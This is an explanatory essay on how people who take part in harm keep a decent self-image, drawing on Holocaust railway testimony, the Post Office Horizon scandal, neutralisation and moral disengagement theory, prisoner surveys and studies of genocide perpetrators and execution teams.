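# Why people who contribute to harm rarely see themselves as the bad guys

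## What needs explaining about people who take part in harm?

People who take part in harmful projects usually still think of themselves as decent. Social psychologists, criminologists, historians and philosophers have all tried to explain how. Their explanations cover soldiers who carry out the violence, officials who approve it, employees who keep quiet about harm and citizens who help fund it. All of these people are contributors because their work, money or consent helps a harmful project along.

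A genocide, unlike a murder, needs thousands of people to turn up and do their jobs. Most people want to be good, or at least to believe that they are, so harm on that scale depends on many people who would rather not do wrong. Afterwards, very few of them say they did wrong.

### The men who signed for the trains

The German state railway, the Reichsbahn, played a very large part in the Holocaust, and most of that work was ordinary railway work. According to *Deportation of the Jews during the Holocaust*, a page by Israel's Holocaust memorial, Yad Vashem, railway officials, security police, ministries and town authorities together ran the deportation system that sent more than half of the victims to their deaths. The railway had about 1.1 million workers by the summer of 1944, according to nsdoku, Munich's documentation centre on the Nazi period. Only some of them dealt with deportation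 trains, and their jobs included finding the wagons, fitting each train into the timetable, driving the engine and sending the bill.

Hans Prause was a Reichsbahn engineer who worked in occupied Poland from March 1941. Claude Lanzmann interviewed him while making the documentary *Shoah* (1985), and EHRI's *Hans Prause*, an entry in a European catalogue of Holocaust archives, summarises the interview. Lanzmann asked about the officials of Referat 33, the office for special trains, who had signed off on transports of Jews. Prause replied that nobody could have expected these men to know what was in the trains, that the trains would have gone without their signatures, and that anyone who refused orders would have been punished. He also defended orders he had signed himself by saying that the trains would have run anyway.

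Prause told Lanzmann that he had never held a Nazi worldview. He called the pogrom of November 1938 terrible, and said that a Polish woman had sent him a testimonial of good conduct after the war. He also said he had learned of the killings in a railway canteen at Malkinia, before the destruction of the Warsaw ghetto. On leave in Hamburg at the end of 1942, he told some colleagues about Treblinka, one of two killing centres in his region. One colleague insisted that no German could do such a thing, and then began to cry.

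Prause first defended Referat 33 by saying that the men who scheduled the trains could not have known the truth. That is hard to believe when an engineer had learned it in a canteen. Lanzmann argued that Walter Stier, who ran the office, must have known, because the trains went to Treblinka full and came back empty. Prause answered that Stier could not have prevented the killings. That may be true, but Lanzmann had asked whether Stier knew about them.

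Stier also gave Lanzmann an interview. In the extract in Facing History's school lesson *The "Special Trains"*, he agrees that he knew about the trains to Treblinka and Auschwitz, and says they could not have reached their destination without him. He denies having known that Treblinka meant extermination, saying that he never went there and stayed at his desk: "I was strictly a bureaucrat!" Taken literally, the two men contradict each other, since Prause thought the signatures made no difference and Stier thought the trains depended on him.

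In *Deutsche Reichsbahn and Deportation*, the historian Kill (2023) found no hint of an objection to the deportations in the surviving papers of the German transport ministry or the minutes of the railway's operating offices, even when officials were squeezing 5,000 people onto a train of no more than 60 cars. Raul Hilberg, the leading historian of the subject, went further, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, an online encyclopaedia. He found that nobody in the organisation resigned or objected, and hardly anyone asked for a transfer. Minutes are a poor guide to private feelings, so some of these officials may have minded a good deal. But if Hilberg is right, none of them tested what would happen if they refused.

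People give the same sort of testimony in peacetime and in democracies, after harms that are in no way comparable to genocide. British courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 subpostmasters, who run local post offices, between 1999 and 2015 because of faulty software called Horizon. *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, in The Independent, reports that a public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, said that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused the harm (Post Office, 2025). One former executive, Angela van den Bogerd, told the inquiry that she was truly sorry for the devastation and added, "I didn't knowingly do anything wrong" (The Sunday Post). The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote that a number of employees, senior and not so senior, knew or should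 have known that Horizon could make errors. He said many witnesses were "very reluctant to accept it" (The Independent).

### Three ways to avoid the verdict

A contributor who never reaches the verdict "I am doing wrong" may have stopped short of it at any of three points:

- **Not seeing the harm.** Stier said he did not know what happened at Treblinka.
- **Seeing the harm, but not one's own part in it.** Prause said the trains would have gone anyway.
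- **Seeing one's own part, but thinking it justified.** The victims deserve it, say, or the alternative would be worse.

Research on teenage crime produced much the same list. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) argued against a then-popular theory that delinquents live by a morality in which theft and violence are good. They reasoned that such delinquents would feel indignant when caught, like martyrs, but many seem to feel guilty instead. Delinquents also often admire honest people, and they observe limits on whom they may rob ("don't steal from friends"). Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence for guilt was clinical or impressionistic.

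On their account, delinquents accept the ordinary rules but add their own exceptions to the ones the law already allows, such as self-defence and necessity. A delinquent may say that he only borrowed the car, so nobody got hurt, or that the shopkeeper he robbed was a crook and had it coming. He may also say that he grew up in a slum among bad companions and has no more control over where he ends up than a billiard ball. These excuses correspond fairly closely to the three ways above, and the psychologist Albert Bandura later built a broader theory, moral disengagement, on a similar idea.

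Prause's remark about punishment fits the scheme least well. Someone who pleads duress may recognize the harm and his part in it, and even agree that the act was wrong, but still hold that nobody can blame him for it. In *The Mark of Responsibility*, a paper in legal philosophy, Gardner (2004) observes that people want their wrongs to have been justified and, failing that, excused. Duress is an excuse of this kind. For practical purposes it belongs with the third way, because the contributor again recognizes what he did but doesn't conclude that he is a bad guy.

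Each of the main explanations for how contributors stay comfortable addresses one or more of these points. In wilful ignorance, people avoid information that would show their actions to be harmful, so they don't see the harm. The replacement excuse ("if I don't do it, someone else will") makes a person's own part seem smaller. Belief in a just cause or a lesser evil provides a justification. Dehumanisation, seeing or treating people as less than fully human, could make the harm look either smaller or permissible.

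### Why anyone bothers

People who contribute to harm would have no reason to avoid seeing themselves as bad if they did not care about their moral self-image, which is their view of how good or bad they are. A customer who returns extra change that the cashier would never have missed may be protecting her moral self-image. She thinks of herself as honest, and keeping the money would undermine that view.

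Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one wants to be true. For example, a man on a diet dislikes the number on his bathroom scales, so he moves them to a flatter bit of floor and tries again. If he had liked the number, he would have accepted it. He hasn't lied to himself, but checking an unwelcome answer harder than a welcome one is enough to bias what he ends up believing.

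Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs, which they may relieve by changing the beliefs. The psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory in 1957. For example, a woman who thinks flying is bad for the climate might feel this discomfort after booking a weekend in Lisbon. She could relieve it by cancelling, but it is easier to decide that the plane would have gone anyway.

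### Before the act and after it

People can justify an act beforehand, which allows them to do it, or afterwards, which helps them live with having done it. *Self-Serving Justifications* (Shalvi et al., 2015) gives the example of a man on a business trip to his home town who takes his father to an expensive restaurant and considers claiming the bill as a travel expense. Before claiming, he tells himself that the rules are unclear and that his father always has good business advice. After claiming, he tells himself that he gave five dollars to a panhandler outside the restaurant, which he would not have done if he had stayed at home.

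Whether people justify harm before or after they do it matters for prevention. If they need a justification before they can act, taking it away might stop them, but if they only find one later, taking it away mostly makes them feel worse about what they have already done. Sykes and Matza thought that justifications often come first, which was the novel part of their theory. Later criminologists found only limited support for this for first offences. Several of them proposed a loop instead, in which a person justifies the first offence afterwards and so already has a justification before the second.

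A loop of this kind would fit the railway's work, which was repetitive. The railway ran 184 transports from Berlin alone, the first on 18 October 1941. But Kill's history also points to procedures that existed before the first transport. The operating offices planned deportation trains under the same rules as charter trains, with authorised customers, billing addresses and reduced group fares, and the Reichsbahn had already run special trains to the Nuremberg party rallies. Officials could treat a deportation as a familiar procedure, which therefore seemed legal. Kill conjectures that billing the fares correctly could have left them feeling exonerated. If so, that would explain how someone could start such work without feeling that he had crossed a line.

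### Belief and excuse

A sincere belief is also different from an excuse made for an audience. Stier and Prause were talking to a filmmaker decades after the war, and the Post Office's witnesses were answering a barrister in public. People in that position have reasons to say things they do not believe, and we cannot tell from their words alone which of these speakers did.

One clue is a defence that keeps moving. The sociologist Cohen (2001), in *States of Denial*, describes what happened after he and a colleague at B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation, reported on the torture of Palestinian detainees. The official and mainstream response was that it did not happen; that the organisation was biased or gullible; that something did happen, but it was not torture; and that it was morally justified anyway. A person could sincerely hold any one of these views. Nobody can consistently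 hold the first and the last together, so anyone who slides from one to the other as the evidence comes in is probably defending a position and not reporting a belief. (Different people may of course have held different views, in which case each of them could have been sincere.)

Many cases fall somewhere between lying and sincere belief. Cohen, who grew up in a white family in apartheid South Africa, remembers looking out one winter night, at twelve or thirteen, at the old Zulu watchman huddled over a charcoal fire, before getting into a bed with flannel sheets and a hot water bottle. He sensed that something was wrong, but he could not live with that awareness all the time, and for weeks or months he would lose it without deciding to. He later saw something similar among Israeli liberals who knew about the torture, and distinguished "the crude lying of cynical apologists" from the bad faith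 of people who try to look innocent by not noticing. It seems wrong to call such people liars, but calling them ignorant excuses them too easily.

### Explaining a belief does not refute it

Knowing why a justification is comfortable does not show that it is false. Sykes and Matza said they were studying what a delinquent's claim to lack responsibility does for him, and they left open whether the claim was valid.

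Prause may well have been right that the trains would have run without a given signature, though he had every reason to want this to be true. The railway was enormous, and if nobody was refusing, a replacement would have been easy to find. His claim that the officials could not have known is much weaker, because the canteen and the empty trains are evidence against it. The claim's convenience to him is only a reason to check it. Even if the trains would have run regardless, whether that made it all right to sign is a moral question that no finding about Prause's psychology can answer.

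### How researchers test these explanations

Prause spoke to Lanzmann after the events, so what he said may be what he thought in 1942 or something he worked out later. Because interviews have this limit, psychologists also rely on surveys and experiments. Three terms come up often in judging those studies.

A correlation is a tendency of two things to go together. Suppose that people who rate a group as less human also favour treating it more harshly. This correlation could arise because the ratings lead to the harshness, because the harshness leads to the ratings, or because something else, such as fear, produces both. To separate these possibilities, researchers run experiments in which they randomly assign participants to different conditions.

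In a preregistered study, researchers record their prediction and method of analysis before they see the data. Otherwise they can try twenty analyses and publish only the one that gave the result they wanted, sometimes without realising it, because psychologists are prone to motivated reasoning too. A replication repeats an earlier study with new participants to see whether the result holds. One failed replication does not prove that the original effect was imaginary, since the new study may have been too small or different in some important way. If several large, careful replications fail, that is a good reason to stop relying on the original result.

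## Do people who have done harm think well of themselves?

Two interviews are too few to show how common Hans Prause and Walter Stier's attitude was. Prisoners are a better test because a court has told each of them that he did wrong, and there are enough of them in one place to survey.

Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014), in *Behind bars but above the bar*, asked prisoners to compare themselves anonymously with other people on nine traits. The participants were 85 inmates of a prison in south-east England, aged 18 to 34 and mostly serving time for violence or robbery, according to Jarrett (2014), in *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest*. They rated themselves above the average prisoner on all nine traits. They also rated themselves above the average member of the public on eight: morality, kindness, self-control, compassion, generosity, dependability, trustworthiness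 and honesty. On the ninth, obeying the law, they rated themselves about the same as the average member of the public.

Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect, and it is not always a mistake. If a few terrible drivers lower the average, most drivers really are better than average. It is hard to argue the same about the honesty of convicted robbers. Still, the study covered only a small group of volunteers, and Colorado Probation's *Behind bars but above the bar*, a summary for probation officers, warns that the wording of the questions may have affected the answers. It is also possible that a man imprisoned for one fight is kinder than most people for the rest of the year.

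"Kind" and "moral" are so vague that almost anyone can find a sense in which the words describe them. "Law-abiding" is much harder for a prisoner to interpret favorably, which may be why these men claimed to be only average on that trait.

### Nearly everyone does it

People outside prison rate themselves in much the same way. For *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) recruited 308 people online and kept 270 for their main analysis. Participants rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, using a seven-point scale. Ten traits were moral (honest, disloyal), ten concerned competence and drive (hard-working, illogical) and ten concerned sociability (warm, rude). The mean honesty rating was 5.93 for themselves and 4.44 for the average person.

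Part of that gap is reasonable. People know less about strangers than about themselves, so they should place a stranger nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay tried to work out how much of the gap this caution could explain:

- They measured how steeply each person's ratings rose as the traits became more desirable. For moral traits the average slope was 0.76 when people rated themselves and 0.21 when they rated the average person.
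- They measured how far each person's self-description resembled everyone else's. For moral traits the resemblance was close, because nearly everyone claimed to be honest and fair. Anyone reasoning from their own case should therefore have expected other people to look nearly as good.
- They worked backwards from the ratings of the average person to the self-ratings that would have been consistent with them. For moral traits, the consistent slope was only 0.25.

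The difference between 0.25 and 0.76 is the part they call irrational.

| Kind of trait | Gap in slope between self and average person | Part that caution does not explain | People who inflated their own traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.54 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Competence and drive | 0.49 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.26 | none | 50% |

"Irrational" may be a little strong, because the calculation uses people's self-ratings to measure what people are like. If most participants flattered themselves, their lower opinion of the average person could be more accurate. Tappin and McKay accept that self-ratings may not match real character. They object that people interpret "fair" generously when rating themselves but not when rating others. They add that underrating strangers might be useful, because trusting a cheat can do more harm than doubting an honest person.

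The study did not measure how anyone behaved. According to *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, some earlier studies found that feeling morally superior had no effect on behaviour, while in others people behaved somewhat better afterwards. In any case, if nine people in ten inflate their own virtue, a contributor's good opinion of himself is very weak evidence of what he has done.

*The Dark Side of High Self-Esteem* (Baumeister, Smart and Boden, 1996) argued that violence comes more often from people who think highly of themselves, and feel that someone has challenged that view, than from people who dislike themselves. It added that, if this is true, popular campaigns to raise self-esteem could make violence worse.

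### Admitting the crime

Most prisoners do not seem to deny that they did wrong, even though denial could help them keep a high opinion of themselves. Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners*, questioned 85 men in two British prisons, most of them there for sexual offences, and 67 men living nearby. The prisoners were more likely to admit than to deny guilt, blame and fault. On a seven-point scale of moral wrongness, they rated their own crime 5.86 and the same crime committed by somebody else 5.99, which is not a meaningful difference. They did not generally blame a hard life for their crimes either.

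The prisoners excused their crimes in subtler ways than denying them. Most said they had not intended the crime. They thought their own crimes were less planned, less in character and less likely to be repeated than other prisoners' crimes. At least half of them believed that more than 50% of the population had committed violent, sexual or drug offences. Only 9% of the men outside prison believed this about sexual offences. The prisoners also expected to improve more over the next five years than the men outside prison did.

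So a man can think he did something very wrong and still think he is no worse than most people. His moral self-image depends on the second judgment. Some of the men may have learned that admitting guilt is received better in prison than denying it, but most filled in the questionnaire in private.

The prisoners also had more to explain away than most people who contribute to large harms. A convicted robber has been tried and sentenced, while nobody ever charged most of the Reichsbahn's timetable staff. If the robber can still think he is more moral than the public, a timetable clerk should find it easy to think the same of himself.

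### Two sides of the same quarrel

Most harm never reaches a court. For *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990), Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman asked people to write about a time when someone had angered them and a time when they had angered someone else. According to *The Victim & Offender Magnitude Gap* (Peters, 2023), a master's thesis that reviews 21 articles on the subject, 63 people wrote 55 victim stories and 58 perpetrator stories. Nearly everyone wrote both kinds, so the differences between the stories cannot come from perpetrators being nastier people.

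When people wrote as perpetrators, they usually described their actions as understandable and the incident as closed. When they wrote as victims, they described the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or senseless, and the harm and the grievance as continuing. The researchers suggest that this difference is how some quarrels escalate. A victim puts up with several provocations in silence and then gets angry, but the perpetrator has noticed only the last one and thinks the victim is overreacting.

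One weakness of this design is that people chose their own incidents, so they may have remembered a serious wrong they suffered and a mild one they committed. Later studies avoided this problem by having everyone judge the same act. In *I and My Friends are Good People*, participants read a short story about rude behaviour. Those who imagined being the rude person rated the behaviour more favourably than those who imagined being treated rudely (4.52 against 3.74), and thought its cause was more temporary. The effect was modest, but the two groups differed only in the role they were asked to imagine.

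Victims distort things too. Peters describes experiments by Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) in which people read the same story and then retold it from one side. The "perpetrators" left out or softened details, the "victims" added aggravating ones, and both groups made more errors than a control group with no side to take. A victim's account is therefore not necessarily accurate. However, in another study in the review, 408 people recalled harm they had committed, suffered or witnessed, and both witnesses and victims rated the harm as more severe than perpetrators did. That suggests the perpetrator's view is usually the one that differs from the others. Perpetrators don't always play down the harm, though. Among 107 couples, the partner who had done something hurtful overestimated how badly the other had taken it.

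Baumeister named this difference the magnitude gap. In his book *Evil*, which *The Judge's Blind Spot* quotes, he defines it as the discrepancy between how much an act matters to the perpetrator and how much it matters to the victim. Some of the gap is real. A burglar gets fifty pounds for a stolen laptop, while the owner may have lost ten years of photographs. If the burglar remembers the theft as minor, he is right about what it meant to him, but he is wrong if he judges the harm he did by that. An official who scheduled deportation trains could make the same mistake every working day, because each train was a small part of his timetable.

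People might also play down the harm because they expect someone to judge them. McCarthy, Rivers and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is the victim-perpetrator asymmetry stronger in situations where blame is being assigned?* by telling half their participants that the researchers wanted to know who was more to blame. The gap between victims' and perpetrators' estimates of the harm stayed the same, both for an imagined incident and for real ones that people recalled. This is some evidence that perpetrators believe their smaller estimates, although a line of survey instructions puts much less pressure on people than a trial would.

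### The myth of pure evil

Harm often looks senseless to its victims, so it is natural to guess that whoever did it had a senseless motive. This may be part of the appeal of what Baumeister calls the myth of pure evil, the belief that evil people hurt the innocent for pleasure and know that they are evil. Henderson, in *Unmasking Malevolence*, finds the myth in superhero comics, where the X-Men fight a group called the Brotherhood of Evil Mutants. Real violent groups seldom choose such names. According to NCJRS, a US government library of crime research, Baumeister's book gives four root causes of evil. Sadistic pleasure fits the myth, but the other three, material gain, threatened egotism and idealism, do not.

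Williams (2020), in *The Complexity of Evil*, describes an encounter with the myth. In April 2015 he was about to open an exhibition about low-level members of the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 and under which well over a million people died. A woman looking at one of the portraits said you could see the evil in the man's eyes. Williams had interviewed the man, a farmer, and saw none. He was almost certain that she would not have seen it either if the picture had been hanging somewhere else.

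Williams draws on his interviews with former cadres and on research on other genocides to sort people's motives for taking part into those that come from a person's own side, those that come from how he sees the victims, and those that come from self-interest. Any one motive can be enough for someone to take part. He describes several Cambodians, including Chandara, "a fearful volunteer"; Sokong, "a coerced killer with a conscience"; Sopheak, an interrogator trying to uncover networks of enemies; and Sokphary, a unit leader who felt responsible for the women and men under her. Williams concludes that most of these motives are banal and resemble the ones people act on in the rest of their lives.

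He separates motives from what he calls facilitative factors, which make it easier to take part but would not make anyone do it. Thinking well of oneself is probably a facilitative factor. Few people would join in a killing to feel decent, but someone who already has a reason to join will find it easier if he can still think of himself as decent.

Williams also objects to dividing people into perpetrators, victims, bystanders and rescuers, because one person can be several of these. Sokha, for example, was a child guard before the regime turned on him. Someone with that history can truthfully describe himself as a victim, and would probably rather do that than describe himself as a perpetrator.

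The political scientist Scott Straus reached broadly similar conclusions about Rwanda in *The Order of Genocide* (2006). In 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in Rwandan prisons. Most were ordinary farmers, and few described a long-standing hatred of their Tutsi neighbours. They talked more about fear of the advancing Tutsi-led rebels, anger at the killing of the president, and pressure from other Hutu men, who might punish anyone who stayed at home. (The sociologist Aliza Luft has argued that dehumanising talk in Rwanda often followed the killing instead of causing it.)

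A man who killed because he feared the rebels or his neighbours can explain what he did without making himself the villain. The war and the pressure were real, so his explanation may be partly true.

### Eichmann in two cities

Adolf Eichmann ran the SS office that organised the deportation of Jews from across Europe. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, he said that he had obeyed orders. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial, and in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she described him as "terribly and terrifyingly normal" (quoted in Williams) and simply thoughtless about the moral consequences of what he did. She rejected the idea that such men were psychopaths or fanatics, and used the phrase "the banality of evil" to mean that people could commit monstrous acts without monstrous motives.

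*Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), by the historian and philosopher Bettina Stangneth, draws on evidence from before Eichmann's trial. In 1957, in Buenos Aires, Eichmann recorded long conversations with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist and former SS volunteer, often with other Nazi sympathisers in the room. He presented himself as an idealist who had fought for his people. He said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews he counted in Europe, and he regretted that they had not. Stangneth concluded that Eichmann was a convinced antisemite who played the role of a grey official in court. Arendt had seen only extracts from the Sassen conversations.

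In Jerusalem Eichmann was on trial for his life and had every reason to look unimportant. In Buenos Aires he was among old Nazis and had reason to boast, so what he said there isn't automatically more honest. But it fits his conduct better. In Hungary in 1944 he kept pressing for deportations when Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, was trying to halt them. A man who only wanted to obey his superiors would presumably have stopped. Arendt knew about this and thought he was being loyal to Hitler's wishes over Himmler's. She may be right, but even that explanation makes him sound much less thoughtless.

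So Stangneth probably has the stronger argument about Eichmann's motives. The two versions differ less about his opinion of himself, because he did not present himself as the bad guy in either. In Jerusalem he described himself as a dutiful official who would have had a bad conscience only if he had disobeyed, and in Buenos Aires as a soldier in a just war.

### How far to believe them

Eichmann's case is unusual because someone recorded him before his arrest. For most perpetrators, as for Prause and Stier, only the later account exists.

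Rwandan law offered lighter sentences to people who confessed. Straus interviewed men who had already confessed and been sentenced, so they had less reason to lie about whether they had killed. They still had a reason to say that others had forced them, because some could hope for early release and would then have to live near the survivors. Former low-level Khmer Rouge members had less to fear from the courts, because the tribunal in Cambodia pursued senior leaders and those most responsible. But the regime had been gone for 36 years by the time of Williams's exhibition.

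Even people who want to tell the truth about the harm they did may not remember all of it. At hearings in South Africa after apartheid, perpetrators could get out of prison by disclosing everything they remembered. Peters reports that many could not recall things their victims described in detail, and suggests that the perpetrators took in less at the time because the violence was routine for them, while it terrified their victims. This is hard to establish, because shame or loyalty to friends could also keep someone silent. If Peters is right, a perpetrator can honestly describe less harm than he caused.

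How useful such testimony is depends on what it is supposed to show. If a man says he would have been shot for refusing, researchers can look for records of what happened to others who refused, but they mostly have only his word that he was afraid.

Researchers who listen to perpetrators long enough may also start to see things their way. Baumeister thought this carried a "genuine moral danger", because events seem less serious from the perpetrator's side. Williams is less worried, as long as researchers don't play down the acts themselves, and he thinks people who study victims face a similar risk of exaggerating. That seems fair, given the results of the retelling experiments.

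### People who enjoy it, and people who know

A reviewer quoted on Macmillan's page for *Evil* says Baumeister shows that pure evil is "largely a myth". The word "largely" is needed because some people do enjoy cruelty. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) point out that while most people feel distress after hurting an innocent person, others find it pleasant or exciting. Herbert reports in *Everyday Sadism* that in their experiments, people with several kinds of unpleasant personality would hurt an innocent opponent when it was easy. Only the sadists attacked harder once they realised the opponent would not fight back, and only they would spend time and effort to get the chance to hurt the opponent.

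That is evidence about motive, and knowing that someone enjoys cruelty does not tell us what he thinks of himself. A sadist may believe that his victims deserve to suffer, or he may not care whether he is a good person and so have no moral self-image to protect.

Other people do harm knowing that it is wrong. Many thieves would agree that stealing is wrong, but they want the money. Someone acting under a threat, as Sokong apparently was, may hate what he is doing but be too frightened to stop. Some perpetrators live with guilt for decades.

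The claim that contributors "rarely" see themselves as the bad guys must therefore be fairly narrow. It can mean that most people who have done harm do not describe themselves as bad people when researchers ask. Most of the prisoners whom Taylor and colleagues questioned admitted to having done wrong, so the claim cannot mean that such admissions are rare. There are also exceptions. In Tappin and McKay's study, 27 of the 270 people did not inflate their moral qualities at all, and a few people in a group of 85 prisoners could easily despise themselves without it showing in the group's average.

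No one can put a percentage on "rarely" either, because no researcher has a random sample of the people who took part in a genocide, or a record of what they thought of themselves at the time. Some who came to see themselves as bad may be missing from the research because they killed themselves or declined to be interviewed.

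## How do people set aside moral standards they still hold?

Most of the prisoners whom Taylor and colleagues questioned agreed that their crimes were wrong. The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura developed the best-known theory of how people break moral rules they still believe in. In what he called moral disengagement, people keep their moral standards but stop applying them to a particular act.

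*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) starts with how people normally restrain themselves. As they grow up, they adopt standards of right and wrong. They then monitor what they do, judge it against those standards and the circumstances, and approve of or condemn themselves accordingly. Because they anticipate the condemnation, it affects them before they act. For example, a cashier leaves a twenty in the till because she imagines how she would feel after pocketing it.

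On this theory, self-condemnation restrains people only when something activates it, so the same person can behave well in one setting and badly in another without any change in her values. Bandura's main example is the army. He argued that armies turn civilians into fighters without altering their personalities or moral standards, by redefining killing so that soldiers can do it without condemning themselves.

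### Four points and eight mechanisms

Bandura thought people could switch off self-condemnation at four points: the act, their own part in it, its consequences and the victim. He described eight mechanisms for doing so. Suppose Karen sells portable gas heaters and has heard that one model leaks carbon monoxide. She thinks poisoning people is wrong, but she also wants to keep her job.

Three mechanisms change how the act looks. Moral justification means presenting the harm as serving a worthy purpose, as when Karen tells herself that poor families would freeze without a cheap heater. Euphemistic labelling means giving the harm a mild name, as her sales team does by calling the leaks "ventilation issues". Advantageous comparison means contrasting the act with something worse, such as a rival's heater that catches fire. Bandura considered these three the most powerful set because a good purpose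 can remove someone's guilt and also make them proud of the harm. If Karen believes she is keeping families warm, she will probably sell more heaters.

Two mechanisms let Karen see her own part in the harm as smaller. Displacement of responsibility means treating the act as the decision of someone in authority. Her manager set the sales target, and the regulator approved the valve. Diffusion of responsibility means spreading the act across so many people that nobody feels responsible for it. Engineers designed the valve, marketing wrote the advert, and Karen only covers the north-west. She can think this way and still be a diligent employee. Bandura distinguished duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's work, and he thought the best functionaries feel a strong sense of duty but no accountability. Walter Stier, who ran the office for special trains and called himself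 strictly a bureaucrat, sounds like one of them.

Bandura counted disregarding the consequences and distorting them as one mechanism. Karen can leave the complaints folder unopened, or decide that the customers' headaches came from flu. Distance from the victims makes this easier. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, fewer people obeyed when the victim's pain was more evident to them.

The last two mechanisms concern the victim. Dehumanisation might lead Karen to think of her customers as a rough lot who hardly notice a headache. Attribution of blame means holding the victims or the circumstances responsible. Karen might think the customers should have opened a window, as page 14 of the manual told them to. Bandura thought that harm presented as justified could be worse for victims than open cruelty, because they may come to believe they deserve it.

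Some of what Karen tells herself could be true. Cold does kill people, and if the regulator tested the heater properly, she has some reason to trust it.

Bandura's example of a salesman is Frank Terpil, a former CIA man who sold weapons and torture equipment to dictators, including Idi Amin of Uganda. Terpil named his business Intercontinental Technology and said it served "consumer needs". He said of his customers' uses for the weapons, "I don't ever want to know that." Asked about Amin, he replied that people at Dow Chemical had presumably not thought about the consequences of selling napalm either. He also said he could not have stayed in the business if he had thought about consequences all the time: "You have to blank it off." This unusually frank description of disengagement suggests that a person can know roughly what he is avoiding.

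Terpil's arms trade depended on manufacturers to make the weapons, warehouses to store them, and other people to obtain the export licences and ship the goods. Bandura saw the same division of labour in the tobacco industry, where chemists found that ammonia speeds up the body's absorption of nicotine, advertisers targeted young people, and film actors agreed to smoke on screen for a fee. Each of these people could see themselves as a competent professional. Bandura chose these cases because they fit his theory, so they illustrate it well but do not test it.

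### The older list

In 1957, Sykes and Matza described five techniques of neutralisation, most of which closely resemble one of the eight mechanisms.

| Technique of neutralisation | What the delinquent claims | Nearest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Bad friends and a bad neighbourhood made him do it | Displacement of responsibility, or blaming circumstances |
| Denial of injury | The owner can afford the loss | Distorting the consequences |
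| Denial of the victim | The victim had it coming | Attribution of blame |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The police are corrupt and teachers have favourites | None is close |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | He did it for his friends | Moral justification |

Condemning the condemners has no good match in Bandura's list because it shifts attention from the act to the people who disapprove of it. Sykes and Matza write that the delinquent has "changed the subject of the conversation". Bandura also lists diffusion of responsibility and euphemism as separate mechanisms. Both matter more in an office than in a street gang. A boy who steals a bicycle usually knows he is responsible, whereas a company can divide a harmful project into many tasks and give each of them a dull name.

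The theories also differ in what they try to explain. Sykes and Matza wrote about delinquents, while Bandura was interested in how self-control works and fails in anyone, from a child to a head of state. Sykes and Matza were also more cautious. They thought the techniques might not fully shield a delinquent from guilt, and that some delinquents might be too cut off from conventional society to need them.

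The criminologist Volkan Topalli later argued that this last group is important. He wrote that guilt is not an issue for hardened street offenders, because they find their crimes attractive as well as acceptable. Neither theory explains much about such people, since they don't hold the standards they would otherwise need to set aside.

Bryant and colleagues (2017) found two further techniques in the statements of 27 people accused of taking part in the Rwandan genocide. Some appealed to their good character, arguing that a person with their record of good deeds could not have committed such crimes. Others described the threats and losses that they or their own group had suffered. The appeal to good character lets the accused use their view of themselves as moral people as evidence of innocence, without having to explain the killing.

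### The people who carry out executions

Prison executions are a good place to look for moral disengagement, because the staff kill someone deliberately, at close range and as part of their job. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of staff at prisons in three Southern US states. The execution teams did the killing, the support teams comforted the condemned prisoner and the murder victims' families, and the third group were guards with no part in executions. The study covered nearly 250 people, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* (2006).

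Staff said how far they agreed with 19 statements. *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, gives three of them: that the Bible teaches an eye for an eye, that executions are now carried out in ways that minimise suffering, and that murderers have lost the right to life because of the nature of their crimes.

The executioners agreed most with the moral, social and economic justifications for the death penalty. They were also the most ready to disown personal responsibility and to describe the prisoners as less than human. The support teams rejected such statements, and so did the uninvolved guards, though less firmly. Disengagement seems to have depended more on what people did at the execution than on how close they were to it. The support teams were much closer than the uninvolved guards but disengaged less, so the Death Penalty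 Information Center's summary that disengagement rose with closeness to the execution is not quite right.

Bandura later described the executioners' work in an encyclopaedia entry, *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*. At the strap-down, two officers each take a leg, two each take an arm and part of the torso, and a fifth takes the head. A guard at San Quentin prison in California, who strapped down legs at 126 executions, said, "I never pulled the trigger. I wasn't the executioner." He earned an extra $35 each time and called it good money for "baby-sitting".

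Members of execution teams found the work easier with practice, but not all of them were happy about that. One said that his first execution had really affected him and the next two or three had not. "It affected me that it didn't affect me," he said. He had evidently kept enough of his old standard to be troubled by his lack of reaction.

The study compared different people at one time, so it doesn't establish that the executioners disengaged in order to do the job. They may have differed from the others before they started. Someone who already thinks that the Bible demands executions is presumably more willing to join the team. One executioner said, "I wouldn't do it at all if it didn't feel right." If many of his colleagues felt the same, the prisons were selecting people who believed in the death penalty, and the job may not have changed anyone's mind.

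Bandura reports that members of the support teams became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, a change that selection does not easily explain. He attributes it to the victims' families, who told team members in detail how their relatives had died. The change might be disengagement, or the team members might have learned more about the murders and concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the murderers deserved worse than they had first thought.

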